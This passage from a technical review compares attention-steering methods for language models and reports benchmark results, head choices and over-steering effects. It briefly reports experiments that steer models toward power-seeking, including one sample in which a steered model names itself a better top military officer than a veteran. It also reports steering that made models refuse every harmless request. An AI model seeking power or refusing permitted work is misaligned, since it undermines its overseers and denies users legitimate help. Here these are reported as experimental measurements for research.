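| 0.25 | 57.6% | 82.9% |

Reducing the value vectors of the user's text by a quarter did not lower the MMLU score any further, while reducing them by three-quarters lowered it by another 6.6 points. This fits the theory that a model can use context until its weight falls too low, although three settings are too few to locate a threshold. V-Steer doesn't change attention weights, so the result is about weakening context in general.

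Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured the loss of attention directly in *Don't Lose Focus*. They studied a form of activation steering that adds a vector r, scaled by a strength c, to each query to change a behaviour such as truthfulness or power-seeking. This adds c(r·k_j)/√d to the attention logit of token j, where k_j is that token's key. The amount differs between tokens, so steering a behaviour also redirects attention.

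For each head, Luo and colleagues defined the focus tokens as the smallest set of tokens that holds 80% of the attention before steering. In prompts averaging about 250 tokens, this set usually had fewer than 30. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking and measured how the attention mass on these tokens changed for every head and generated token. It fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases, and by at least 25 in 10%.

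The first repair removed from r the main directions in which keys differ from one another. This protected the model's other abilities but largely eliminated the steering, even when the removed directions accounted for only 20% of the variation. This kind of steering therefore depends on redirecting some attention. The final method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), removes only the main directions that separate the keys of focus tokens from those of other tokens. It changes the vector only in the 20% of heads most at risk. SKOP reduced the share of cases with falls of at least 10 points from 31% to 10%.

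Luo and colleagues also steered the model towards power-seeking while it solved 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the power-seeking in each answer from 1 to 4.

| | Correct answers | Answers that wrongly say information is missing | Power-seeking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75% | 0% | 1.15 |
| Ordinary steering | 53% | 11% | 2.50 |
| SKOP | 70% | 1% | 2.43 |

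In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the task is to find the total with a one-fifth tip. Under ordinary steering, the model generated a response saying that the cost of the pizza was not provided. With SKOP, it produced the correct total of $18 and added a remark about building strategic influence.

A control experiment strengthens the case that attention is the cause. SKOP shortens the steering vector in the heads it changes, so the improvement might have come from weaker steering. To test this, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors by the same amount without changing their direction. These vectors had almost the same steering effect, scoring 64.5 on a truthfulness test compared with SKOP's 64.1, but they averaged 36.4 on tests of other abilities, compared with SKOP's 62.6.

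The damage grew with prompt length. When the model had to find a value hidden in a text while following a steered formatting rule, its accuracy under ordinary steering fell from 99.5% at 1,000 tokens to 72.6% at 16,000. At the longer length, accuracy was 88.2% with SKOP and 97.8% without steering. This test covered one model and one formatting rule.

Redirected attention is sometimes worth keeping. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) reports that activation steering derived from an instruction increased audio-language models' attention to sound, especially in later layers, while adding the instruction to the prompt hardly changed it.

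The focus tokens can include an attention sink, so part of the measured loss may be harmless. The same is true of attention steering. In the earlier example, the sink's share of attention fell from 80% to 67.8%, which would count as a loss of more than 10 points by Luo and colleagues' measure. SKOP can't repair losses caused by attention steering, because a constant bias lowers the attention on every unhighlighted token by the same factor. To protect a passage that the answer needs, the user would have to highlight it too.

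## Benchmark results against prompting

The theory explains why extra attention can help or hurt, but researchers need benchmarks, sets of test prompts with automatic scoring, to measure how often each happens with real prompts. Most tests compare a steered model with the same model and prompt without steering. But a user could also improve the prompt, so a harder test of steering gives the unsteered model a prompt with worked examples, clearer wording or marks around the important text.

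### Four recurring tasks

Many later tests reuse the four tasks that Zhang and colleagues chose for PASTA. The prompts in this table are shortened.

| Task | Sample prompt | Highlighted text | Successful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON formatting | Winnie's biography, then a request for her occupation in JSON | The request | Valid JSON; a second score also requires the right occupation |
| Pronoun changing | The biography of Mary, an associate professor, then an instruction to replace "she" and "he" with "they" and give her occupation | The instruction | Changed pronouns |
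| Bias in Bios | A biography that begins "Tania is an Illinois poet" and ends "Tania has the occupation of a/an" | The first sentence | The right occupation is the most probable of 28 |
| CounterFact | Previously Jean Baptiste Pompallier was a bishop, currently he is a cardinal, and he "has the position of" | The second statement | "Cardinal" is more probable than "bishop" |

In the first two tasks, the highlighted text is an instruction. In the other two, it usually contains the answer, so the user has already shown the model where to look. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* gives an example from each of these last two tasks. Qwen3-4B ranked "journalist" first for Tania without steering and "poet" first with SEKA. For Pompallier, Gemma 3 4B chose "bishop" without steering and "cardinal" with SEKA. A good score on these two tasks shows that a model can use a correct highlight,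 which is easier than finding the right sentence by itself.

The original pronoun score measured how many pronouns the model had changed. A public reviewer of the PASTA paper pointed out that an empty answer got full marks because it contained no "she" or "he". SEKA's designers therefore multiply the share of changed pronouns by the share of the biography's other words that the model keeps. A model that changes three of four pronouns and keeps 40 of 50 other words scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, and an empty answer scores zero. Ge and colleagues' formula for this score still rewards a model for deleting a pronoun instead of replacing it, as long as it keeps the other words.

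CounterFact compares the probabilities of only two words. Random guessing therefore scores 50%, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the model would write the new fact. Some Bias in Bios labels are debatable. For example, the biography of an adjunct assistant professor in a psychiatry department is labeled "professor", but Qwen3-4B chose "psychologist" with and without SEKA.

### PASTA on the models of 2023

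Zhang and colleagues compared PASTA with ordinary prompts and with prompts that began with three worked examples. The averages below weight the four tasks equally and use both scores where a task has two.

| | LLaMA-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 67.3% | 45.0% |
| Three worked examples | 73.5% | 59.7% |
| PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 85.9% | 77.8% |
| PASTA, test task included in choosing heads | 95.5% | 85.2% |

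Zhang and colleagues highlight a 22-point gain over prompting with worked examples for LLaMA-7B, but they measured it with the test task included in head profiling. For a new task, 12 points is a better estimate.

The averages also hide a failure on JSON. When profiling included the task, GPT-J usually produced valid JSON but gave the right occupation in only 18.6% of cases, compared with 25.1% without steering and 72.7% with three examples. LLaMA-7B had a milder version of the problem when the heads came from other tasks, producing valid JSON more often while correct occupations fell from 54.9% to 49.1%. The models seem to have followed the highlighted format but lost the fact from the biography. LLaMA-7B avoided this problem when profiling included JSON, giving the right occupation 85.1% of the time.

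Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered LLaMA-7B's pronoun score from 71.8% to 59.1%. On CounterFact, the examples raised the model's score from 58.5% to 87.5% with the original question, but with a reworded question it scored 49.8%, slightly worse than without examples.

Part of PASTA's advantage over prompting came from making up for poorly worded instructions. Rephrasing the instruction raised GPT-J's pronoun score from 39.9% to 76.0% without any steering. Across both models and the two instruction tasks, rephrasing raised the average unsteered score from 47.9% to 67.1%. PASTA averaged 83.5% with the original wording and 86.9% with the new wording, so its advantage shrank by nearly half, from 36 points to 20.

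### Asterisks around the important text

The simplest alternative to attention steering is to put asterisks around the text, as in Markdown. With LLaMA-7B, asterisks around the JSON instruction cut valid output from 60% to 19%, and quotation marks cut it to 5%. Asterisks also lowered the pronoun score from 72% to 39%. Marking a sentence of the biography in Bias in Bios did less harm, and asterisks raised accuracy there from 87.4% to 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such marks were rare in the training data.

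Newer models respond better to text marked with double asterisks. In the SEKA paper's tests, the asterisks improved all three Qwen3 models on all three tasks, with the largest gain on CounterFact, where Qwen3-8B rose from 39.0% to 56.2%. Gemma 3 models gained less, and the 4-billion-parameter version got slightly worse at changing pronouns. Qwen3's training data probably contains much more Markdown than LLaMA-7B's, which may explain the difference between them. Asterisks are free and work through a website, so they are now a reasonable first step before steering.

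### SEKA and PRISM-Δ on Qwen3 and Gemma 3

The next table combines results from *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* with the PRISM-Δ scores from Ge and colleagues. All the models are base models, and all figures are percentages. The SEKA paper leaves out JSON formatting because modern models are almost perfect at it, whereas LLaMA-7B scored 60%.

| Task and model | Unsteered | Asterisks | PASTA | SPA | SEKA | AdaSEKA | PRISM-Δ |
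|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CounterFact** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 65.2 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 69.3 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 84.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 93.9 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 92.5 | 98.9 |
| **Bias in Bios** | | | | | | | |
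| Qwen3-4B | 79.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 68.0 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 37.0 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 48.0 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 46.9 | 93.0 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| **Pronoun changing** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 80.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 96.2 |
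| Qwen3-8B | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 72.6 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 89.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 86.4 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 97.9 |

Steering has its largest effect on CounterFact. Without it, four of the five models do worse than guessing, and the larger Qwen3 models do worse than the smallest, perhaps because they have learned the old facts more firmly. Key editing raises every score above 92%. The exact directions matter less here than the theory behind SEKA suggests, at least for Qwen3. When SEKA's designers replaced the learned directions in the selected heads with random ones, Qwen3-4B still scored 95.0%, but Gemma 3 12B scored only 63.1%.

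A model that starts at 98% on pronoun changing has little room to improve. Qwen3-14B does as well with asterisks as with SEKA, and slightly better with asterisks on Bias in Bios. Gemma 3 4B is the exception, gaining more than 50 points with AdaSEKA. SPA lowers every model's accuracy on Bias in Bios, by as much as 44 points, but it was built for writing code, so Bias in Bios may be a poor test of it.

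The differences between the best methods are small. For Qwen3-4B on CounterFact, PRISM-Δ scores 99.14% and SEKA 99.02%, a difference of six of the 5,000 test prompts. Ge and colleagues count 19 wins or ties in 20 comparisons with the best earlier method, using whichever of their two variants did better. They exclude AdaSEKA from this count because it needs much more memory. Fifteen of the comparisons are on the tasks in the table, and the number of wins or ties among them falls from 14 to 9 if AdaSEKA is included.

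Neither paper tests worked examples or a reworded prompt. On CounterFact, an obvious alternative to steering would be to add a sentence such as "Answer according to the current statement". The results so far show that key editing beats asterisks on the task, but not that it beats good prompting.

Ge and colleagues also tested PRISM-Δ on instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what most people use. The next table gives their scores in percent, without and with steering.

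| Task and model | Base, unsteered | Base, PRISM-Δ | Instruction-tuned, unsteered | Instruction-tuned, PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 99.1 | 58.4 | 99.3 |
| CounterFact, Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 98.1 | 68.4 | 98.6 |
| Bias in Bios, Qwen3-4B | 79.8 | 92.4 | 82.1 | 93.1 |
| Bias in Bios, Gemma 3 4B | 89.9 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3-4B | 93.1 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 97.9 |
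| Pronouns, Gemma 3 4B | 41.3 | 89.1 | 78.5 | 93.2 |

On the pronoun task, steering adds 48 points to the base Gemma 3 4B model's score but only 15 to the instruction-tuned version's, because instruction tuning already provides much of the improvement. Instruction tuning helps much less with conflicts between facts, where steering still adds 30 to 41 points. When the task is to follow an instruction, the gain from steering a base model can therefore be a poor predictor of the gain from steering its instruction-tuned version.

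### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It has 541 prompts with one to three instructions each. One prompt asks what the word "jock" means to the model and requires a two-part answer that never uses the word. The prompt-level score counts an answer as correct only if it follows every instruction.

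Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven instruction-tuned models. They highlighted the list of instructions in IFEval and the two supporting facts in HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs. The table gives prompt-level accuracy for IFEval and exact matches for HotpotQA, in percent.

| Model | IFEval, unsteered | PASTA | SpotLight | HotpotQA, unsteered | PASTA | SpotLight |
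|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 | 54 | 54 | 59 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 | 48 | 51 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 | 59 | 62 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 | 61 | 63 | 63 |

SpotLight raised IFEval accuracy for every model, by 7.7 points on average. With 541 prompts, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gains for most models are probably real, while PASTA's changes of −3 to +3 points could be due to chance. In one example, when asked for two jokes about rockets without commas, Llama 3.1 8B wrote four jokes and used a comma, but with SpotLight it wrote two jokes and used no commas.

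The unsteered scores are oddly low. Qwen2.5 72B scores barely higher than the 7B version, and the steered 3B model beats it. The rewritten prompts may partly explain this. IFEval mixes tasks and instructions in the same sentences, so Venkateswaran and Contractor used another model, Mixtral 8x22B, to move the instructions into a separate list that SpotLight could highlight. If the rewriting lost a detail that the scoring program checks, no model could pass that prompt. The comparison between steered and unsteered models is still fair because both received the same prompts, but the scores aren't comparable with those on the original IFEval.

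On ManyIFEval, which gives the model ten instructions at once, SpotLight raised average prompt-level accuracy from 17% to 23%. Even the steered models broke at least one instruction in more than three-quarters of their answers. On ComplexBench, which mixes writing and reasoning tasks with several kinds of constraint, SpotLight helped most with structure and format. It did nothing for demands such as being helpful, where attending more to the instruction doesn't help the model work out how to follow it.

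In a long conversation, the natural alternative to steering is to repeat the instructions. Venkateswaran and Contractor built five-turn conversations with five instructions that applied throughout. Without steering, accuracy fell by about 20% over the conversation when they gave the instructions only at the start, and by about 5% when they repeated them at every turn. SpotLight did better than repetition even with the instructions given once, and the two worked together. But any user can repeat instructions, and doing so removed most of the decline.

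### Fifteen tasks and a comparison with activation steering

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with prompting, PASTA, SpotLight and five forms of activation steering on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their 15 tasks fall into five groups in their results:

- Six tasks ask the model to answer as if it felt anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. A classifier judges the emotion.
- Four ask it to answer as if it sought power or wealth. One question is whether the model or a veteran would make a better top military officer. With the plain instruction the model chose the veteran, and with InstABoost it chose itself.
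- Two ask factual questions, from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, with an instruction to answer correctly.
- One asks it to complete a sentence respectfully, using prompts that had led to toxic text.
- Two concern requests that the model normally refuses, and there the ranking of the methods differs from that in the other groups.

The next table gives average success rates for the first four groups. Guardieiro and colleagues' summary table lists identical scores for two of the activation methods, which looks like a labelling error, so the activation column uses their results for individual tasks instead. It shows the method with the best average in each group.

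| Group | No instruction | Plain instruction | Best activation steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 4.3% | 69.3% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Power and wealth | 16.0% | 86.0% | 58.5% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Factual questions | 59.0% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Toxicity | 5.0% | 64.0% | 48.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

The plain instruction provides most of the improvement in every group. InstABoost adds 19 points on emotions and 6.5 on power and wealth. It adds nothing on factual questions, which makes sense because an instruction to be correct contains no facts. On toxicity it scores two points lower than the plain instruction. That difference is well within the margin of error for 100 test prompts, but it doesn't support Guardieiro and colleagues' statement that InstABoost consistently improves on the instruction.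 Their search includes the option of no steering, which validation can select on tasks where a boost would do harm.

Activation steering did worse than the instruction alone in all four groups, even with the best of the five methods chosen separately for each task. It did better on some individual tasks. On joy, adding the average difference between hidden states for joyful and other sentences succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 38% for the instruction alone and 66% for InstABoost. On surprise, the same method succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 100% for the instruction alone.

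This comparison favours attention steering because a short sentence can describe each behaviour. Guardieiro and colleagues also computed each emotion vector from 500 sentences expressing that emotion and 500 expressing others. Vectors computed from prompts with and without the instruction might have worked better. Still, the results show that activation steering is a weak choice when users can state what they want.

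### Why results for the same method disagree

PASTA gained almost 19 points in its designers' tests but about one point in the SpotLight tests. SpotLight scored lower than the plain instruction in three of the four groups that Guardieiro and colleagues tested. The next table shows each method's change from the same prompt without steering.

| Method | Tested by | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
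| PASTA | Its designers | Four tasks, LLaMA-7B, heads chosen on other tasks | +18.6 |
| PASTA | Venkateswaran and Contractor | IFEval, average of seven models | +0.9 |
| PASTA | Venkateswaran and Contractor | HotpotQA, average of seven models | +1.3 |
| PASTA | Guardieiro and colleagues | Emotions | +13.0 |
| PASTA | Guardieiro and colleagues | Factual questions | −6.5 |
| PASTA | SEKA's designers | CounterFact, five models | +23 to +54 |
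| PASTA | SEKA's designers | Pronouns, five models | −25 to +26 |
| SpotLight | Its designers | IFEval, average of seven models | +7.7 |
| SpotLight | Guardieiro and colleagues | Emotions | +23.4 |
| SpotLight | Guardieiro and colleagues | Power and wealth | −7.0 |

The results differ partly because the tasks do. On CounterFact, the model has to prefer one of two statements in the prompt, and more attention to the right one is almost all it needs. Following an instruction to write more than 400 words also requires keeping track of length, which attention to the instruction doesn't provide.

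The choice of heads explains some of PASTA's losses. The SEKA paper tested three ways of choosing PASTA's heads and reported the best result for each task. For Qwen3-4B on pronouns, PASTA scored 47.2% with heads from its original search and 95.8% with heads derived from SEKA's selection, compared with 93.1% without steering. On CounterFact, the original search was the best of the three for the same model. The choice of heads is less likely to explain PASTA's failure on Gemma 3 12B, where the pronoun score stayed below 69% with all three methods.

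Researchers proposing rival methods also ran PASTA with settings that may not suit it. Venkateswaran and Contractor steered 75 heads in every model, which is 7% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B but 1.5% of the 5,120 in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran PASTA's code in "exclude" mode. If that code handles separate passages as IBM's version does, highlighting two facts in HotpotQA would have lowered the attention scores of both relative to the answer being written. PASTA's bias was still too strong in another test, where it made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request along with the harmful ones. Guardieiro and colleagues kept heads that ranked in the top 700 of 1,024 on all tasks, a much looser rule than the top 300 to 500 that PASTA's designers used for LLaMA-7B. They also tuned InstABoost's multiplier for each task but left PASTA's fixed.

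The PRISM-Δ paper provides less independent evidence about older methods than it appears to. Its scores for asterisks, PASTA and SPA match those in the SEKA paper to two decimal places, so Ge and colleagues seem to have copied them. For Bias in Bios, the two papers describe using different sets of 5,000 biographies.

Gains are most trustworthy when a competitor also finds them, since competitors have little reason to tune a rival's method generously. Competitors also found gains for PASTA on CounterFact and emotions, for SpotLight on emotions, and for SEKA on the instruction-tuned models. When Ge and colleagues ran SEKA on these models, it raised Qwen3-4B's CounterFact score from 58.4% to 99.2% and Gemma 3 4B's pronoun score from 78.5% to 89.7%.

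## Experiments that vary the strength and the heads steered

Most benchmark comparisons run each method at one setting. To find out how much steering is too much, researchers vary the strength of the boost or the number of heads that receive it, and track several scores. As either increases, the model usually follows the highlighted instruction more often at first. With further increases, it loses the content of the rest of the prompt or writes worse.

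### More heads: format improves before content suffers

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of heads that PASTA steers in LLaMA-7B. With more heads steered, the model more often produced valid JSON and changed pronouns. Past a certain number, it named the right occupation less often and wrote less fluently. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads, which is 5% to 15% of the heads in LLaMA-7B but 11% to 33% of those in GPT-J.

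The top of that range may already be too high for GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues steered 153 of its 448 heads on the JSON task, and the model usually got the format right but rarely the occupation. The choice of heads and the wording of the prompt also mattered. Steering heads chosen for their results on the JSON task alone gave 85.7% valid JSON and 79.4% correct occupations. When most of the instruction came before the biography instead of after it, PASTA gave 77.5% valid JSON and 68.1% correct occupations.

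Changing the multiplier had less effect than changing the number of heads steered. This fits the softmax formula, because a larger multiplier can add little more in heads that already give the instruction most of their attention.

Zhang and colleagues measured fluency by how varied the two-word and three-word sequences in the output are, so repetitive text scores low. They discarded any result that scored below 3.0. The next table shows this score on the pronoun task, along with the share of "she" and "he" that the model changed.

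| Heads steered | LLaMA-7B, changed | LLaMA-7B, fluency | GPT-J, changed | GPT-J, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 6.10 | 39.9% | 5.91 |
| Good on the three other tasks | 83.7% | 4.62 | 91.6% | 3.00 |
| Among the best on at least one of the four tasks | 92.1% | 4.88 | 89.7% | 3.92 |
| Good on all four tasks | 96.4% | 5.43 | 93.0% | 4.91 |
| Best on the pronoun task | 98.5% | 5.92 | 94.7% | 5.07 |

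Steering the heads that suit the task changes more pronouns and also produces more fluent text, so compliance doesn't have to reduce fluency much. But a user with no labelled examples has to rely on heads chosen on other tasks, and with those heads GPT-J's fluency is 3.00, right at the cutoff.

### Higher targets and refusals

Venkateswaran and Contractor raised SpotLight's target on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to blow up on social media as an influencer?" The highlighted instruction is to reply "I cannot answer" to questions about listed topics, such as cybercrime and health, and to answer everything else. As the target rose, both models tested refused more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones.

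IFEval scores stayed fairly stable over the same targets, probably because an instruction such as a ban on commas applies to any answer. The refusal rule, by contrast, depends on what the user asked, and raising attention to the rule reduces attention to the user's question.

At the usual target of 0.1, SpotLight did little of this damage. Across seven models, refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 6.2%, and correct handling of harmless ones by 2%. On CoCoNot, a similar dataset, refusals rose by 4% and correct handling of harmless requests fell by 2%. When asked "How to kidnap the audience's attention in a speech?", Llama 3.1 8B still gave advice about opening hooks and storytelling.

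PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless request while steering only 75 heads, so steering a small share of the heads can still over-steer a model. A test with only harmful requests would not have revealed this, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on such a test.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also compared answers with and without SpotLight, at the target of 0.1, using a reward model that predicts how good people would find an answer. On IFEval, it rated the steered answer higher 55% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 49% for Granite 3.1 8B and 56% for Qwen2.5 7B. On harmless requests, the figures were 48%, 55% and 78%, respectively. Steering every head mildly therefore did not visibly reduce quality in these tests.

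### "How do you define art?"

Guardieiro and colleagues increased the strength of several steering methods while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions as if it were sad or sought power. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded relevance, meaning whether the answer engages with the question, on the same 0-to-2 scale as fluency. Stronger activation steering made the text much less fluent. Relevance fell steeply as SpotLight's target rose, while InstABoost's scores declined slowly. The following table gives the researchers' sample answers to "How do you define art?" when the model was supposed to sound sad. The activation steering method in the table is the one based on average differences between hidden states.

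| Method | Strength | Fluency | Relevance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | Art can reflect pain, sorrow and struggle |
| Activation steering | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Repeats "a sense of" loss, grief and sorrow |
| SpotLight | t = 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Sighs, then calls art a reflection of human experience |
| SpotLight | t = 0.4 | 1 | 0 | Describes only its own sadness |
| InstABoost | M = 3 | 2 | 2 | Sobs, and calls art a fleeting way to express ourselves |
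| InstABoost | M = 19 | 1 | 2 | Calls art a way to express sorrow, longing and loneliness |

At a target of 0.4, SpotLight's answer closely paraphrases the instruction to respond as if feeling sad. Another SpotLight sample, about a corrupt politician, reads "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power," where the last six words come from the instruction. Such copying is a useful warning sign because anyone can spot it without knowing the right answer.

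The curves compare SpotLight and InstABoost at unequal strengths. Guardieiro and colleagues plot InstABoost's multipliers from 3 to 19 on the same axis as strengths from 0.1 to 0.9, so M = 19 lines up with a SpotLight target of 0.9. In a head that starts with 2% of its attention on the instruction, M = 19 raises this to 28%, while a target of 0.9 raises it to 48%. InstABoost may decline slowly partly because the sweep stopped at M = 19, a moderate bias of 2.9.

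InstABoost can also make the model neglect the question. In another sample, the model was instructed to be sad and asked to name the world's longest river. With the instruction alone, it named the Nile in its first lines. With InstABoost, it wrote about a river "carrying with it the tears of the past" and had not named the river when the sample broke off. The relevance scale doesn't measure correctness, so it can miss some of these failures.

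Fluency separated attention methods from activation methods less clearly than Guardieiro and colleagues suggest when they write that attention methods preserve it. On Llama, at the strengths chosen on validation examples, average fluency over the six emotions was 1.76 with the plain instruction, 1.74 with InstABoost, 1.81 with PASTA, 1.42 with SpotLight and 1.20 with the activation method in the table. SpotLight's loss may be specific to Llama, because on Gemma 7B it scored 1.77, close to InstABoost's 1.76. InstABoost lowered Llama's fluency from 1.82 to 1.48 for sadness but raised it from 1.34 to 1.70 for fear.

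### Why steering every head failed for PASTA but not for the others

PASTA's stronger boost might explain why steering every head hurt performance with PASTA but usually helps with SpotLight and InstABoost. To check this, the next table converts each setting to a bias and shows the resulting attention mass for heads that start with three different levels of it.

| Setting | Head at 0.1% | Head at 2% | Head at 10% |
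|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | B = 4.6, to 9.1% | B = 4.6, to 67.1% | B = 4.6, to 91.7% |
| InstABoost, M = 19 | B = 2.9, to 1.9% | B = 2.9, to 27.9% | B = 2.9, to 67.9% |
| SpotLight, t = 0.1 | B = 4.6, to 9.1% | B = 1.6, to 9.3% | B = 0, stays at 10% |
| SpotLight, t = 0.4 | B = 6.0, to 28.6% | B = 3.0, to 29.0% | B = 1.4, to 30.8% |

The attention mass after steering is a better guide to the damage than the size of the bias. In a head that starts with 0.1% of its attention on the instruction, SpotLight with a target of 0.1 adds the same bias as PASTA and still improves the answers, so the size of the bias can't fully explain the damage. The settings differ most in heads that already attend to the instruction, where PASTA adds its full bias and SpotLight adds little or none.

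The last row helps explain the art example. In a head that starts at 2%, a SpotLight target of 0.4 and an InstABoost multiplier of 19 have almost the same effect. In a head that starts at 0.1%, SpotLight raises the instruction's share to 29% and InstABoost only to 2%. If a model has many such heads, SpotLight redirects far more attention in total. Over-steering can come from a few heads that attend to almost nothing but the instruction, or from a moderate increase in attention to it across hundreds of heads.

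Differences in strength could plausibly explain the conflicting results, but so could differences in the models and tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested all-head steering on a base model from 2023, while the SpotLight and InstABoost experiments used newer, instruction-tuned models and other tasks. A direct test would steer every head of one model on the JSON task, raise B in small steps from 0 to 4.6, and record both whether the output is valid JSON and whether the occupation is correct.

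### Which heads and layers to steer

Venkateswaran and Contractor applied SpotLight to different sets of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and scored the results on IFEval. Steering either one head or all the heads in a single layer often did worse than no steering. Steering one head in every layer did better than no steering, and steering every head in every layer did best.

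Steering one whole layer and steering one head per layer both involve 32 heads, so the number of heads can't explain the difference in results. Heads with the same index in different layers have no special connection, so choosing one head per layer this way is close to arbitrary. The result suggests that spreading a mild boost across the model's layers matters more than finding particular heads, though well-chosen heads might do even better.

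*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* also tested random directions in all key heads instead of only the selected ones. The scores below are for a strict version of the pronoun task that counts every gendered pronoun, including "her" and "himself".

| Model | Unsteered | SEKA | Random directions, selected heads | Random directions, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.5% | 93.3% | 88.7% | 37.0% |
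| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.3% | 81.1% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.0% | 97.2% | 51.2% | 58.8% |

Qwen3-4B's score fell from 90.5% without steering to 37.0% with random directions in all heads. The table only partly supports the SEKA paper's claim that this fall proves a user needs both learned directions and selected heads. In the Gemma models, random directions did slightly better in all heads than in the selected ones, and Gemma 3 4B beat its unsteered score in both cases.

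The test also did not include learned directions in all heads, which would isolate the effect of head selection. Other evidence suggests that this setup can work. PRISM-Δ steers every key head and scored slightly higher than SEKA on the standard pronoun task with Qwen3-4B. SEKA's tuning for Gemma 3 12B on Bias in Bios set the threshold for selecting heads to zero, which keeps them all.

The SEKA paper also varies the number of heads steered in a retrieval test with 30 passages, only one of which answers the question. Models usually do better when that passage is near the start or end of the prompt than in the middle. With the middle passages highlighted, steering 41 to 48 of Qwen3-8B's 288 key heads made accuracy about equal across positions, with little loss at the ends. The range of good thresholds for selecting heads is narrow, because those that select 58, 48, 41 and 31 heads run only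 from 0.16 to 0.18.

### Changing logits or rescaling finished weights

Venkateswaran and Contractor compared SpotLight with a version that scales the attention weights to match the target after they are computed. SpotLight did better throughout, and the scaling version got much worse as the target rose. They attribute this to sharp changes in how attention is distributed.

That explanation is incomplete, because scaling the attention weights after the softmax and then dividing by their new total can give the same result as adding a bias to the logits. The tested version must therefore differ in some other way. If it reaches the target exactly, it steers more strongly than SpotLight, which falls well short of high targets. If it leaves out the final division, the weights add up to more than one and the head's output becomes too large. In either case, the result doesn't show that working on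 logits is better in itself.

### Key editing: fluency and a negative gain

Key editing also reduces fluency, which accuracy scores don't measure. Ge and colleagues report a fluency score of 4.64 without steering, 3.68 with SEKA and 4.13 with PRISM-Δ, so PRISM-Δ reduces fluency about half as much as SEKA does.

A test of SEKA on 500 examples varied each of its settings. Results were most sensitive to the gain and the threshold for selecting heads, and too much gain made them worse. As with PRISM-Δ, the best gain for Qwen3-8B was much higher on CounterFact (2.40) than on pronouns (0.19), probably because the model can neglect the unhighlighted text on CounterFact and still do the task. On the pronoun task, it has to follow the instruction and also reproduce the biography.

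Gemma 3 12B did best with a negative gain on the pronoun task but with positive SEKA gains on CounterFact and Bias in Bios, and this difference remains unexplained. A negative gain could raise attention to the instruction if the part of the key that it shrinks lowers the logit for most queries. Alternatively, attending less to this instruction might help the model follow it. Measuring the attention mass on the instruction with gains of −0.5 and +0.5 would show which explanation is true.

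### Choosing a strength without labelled data

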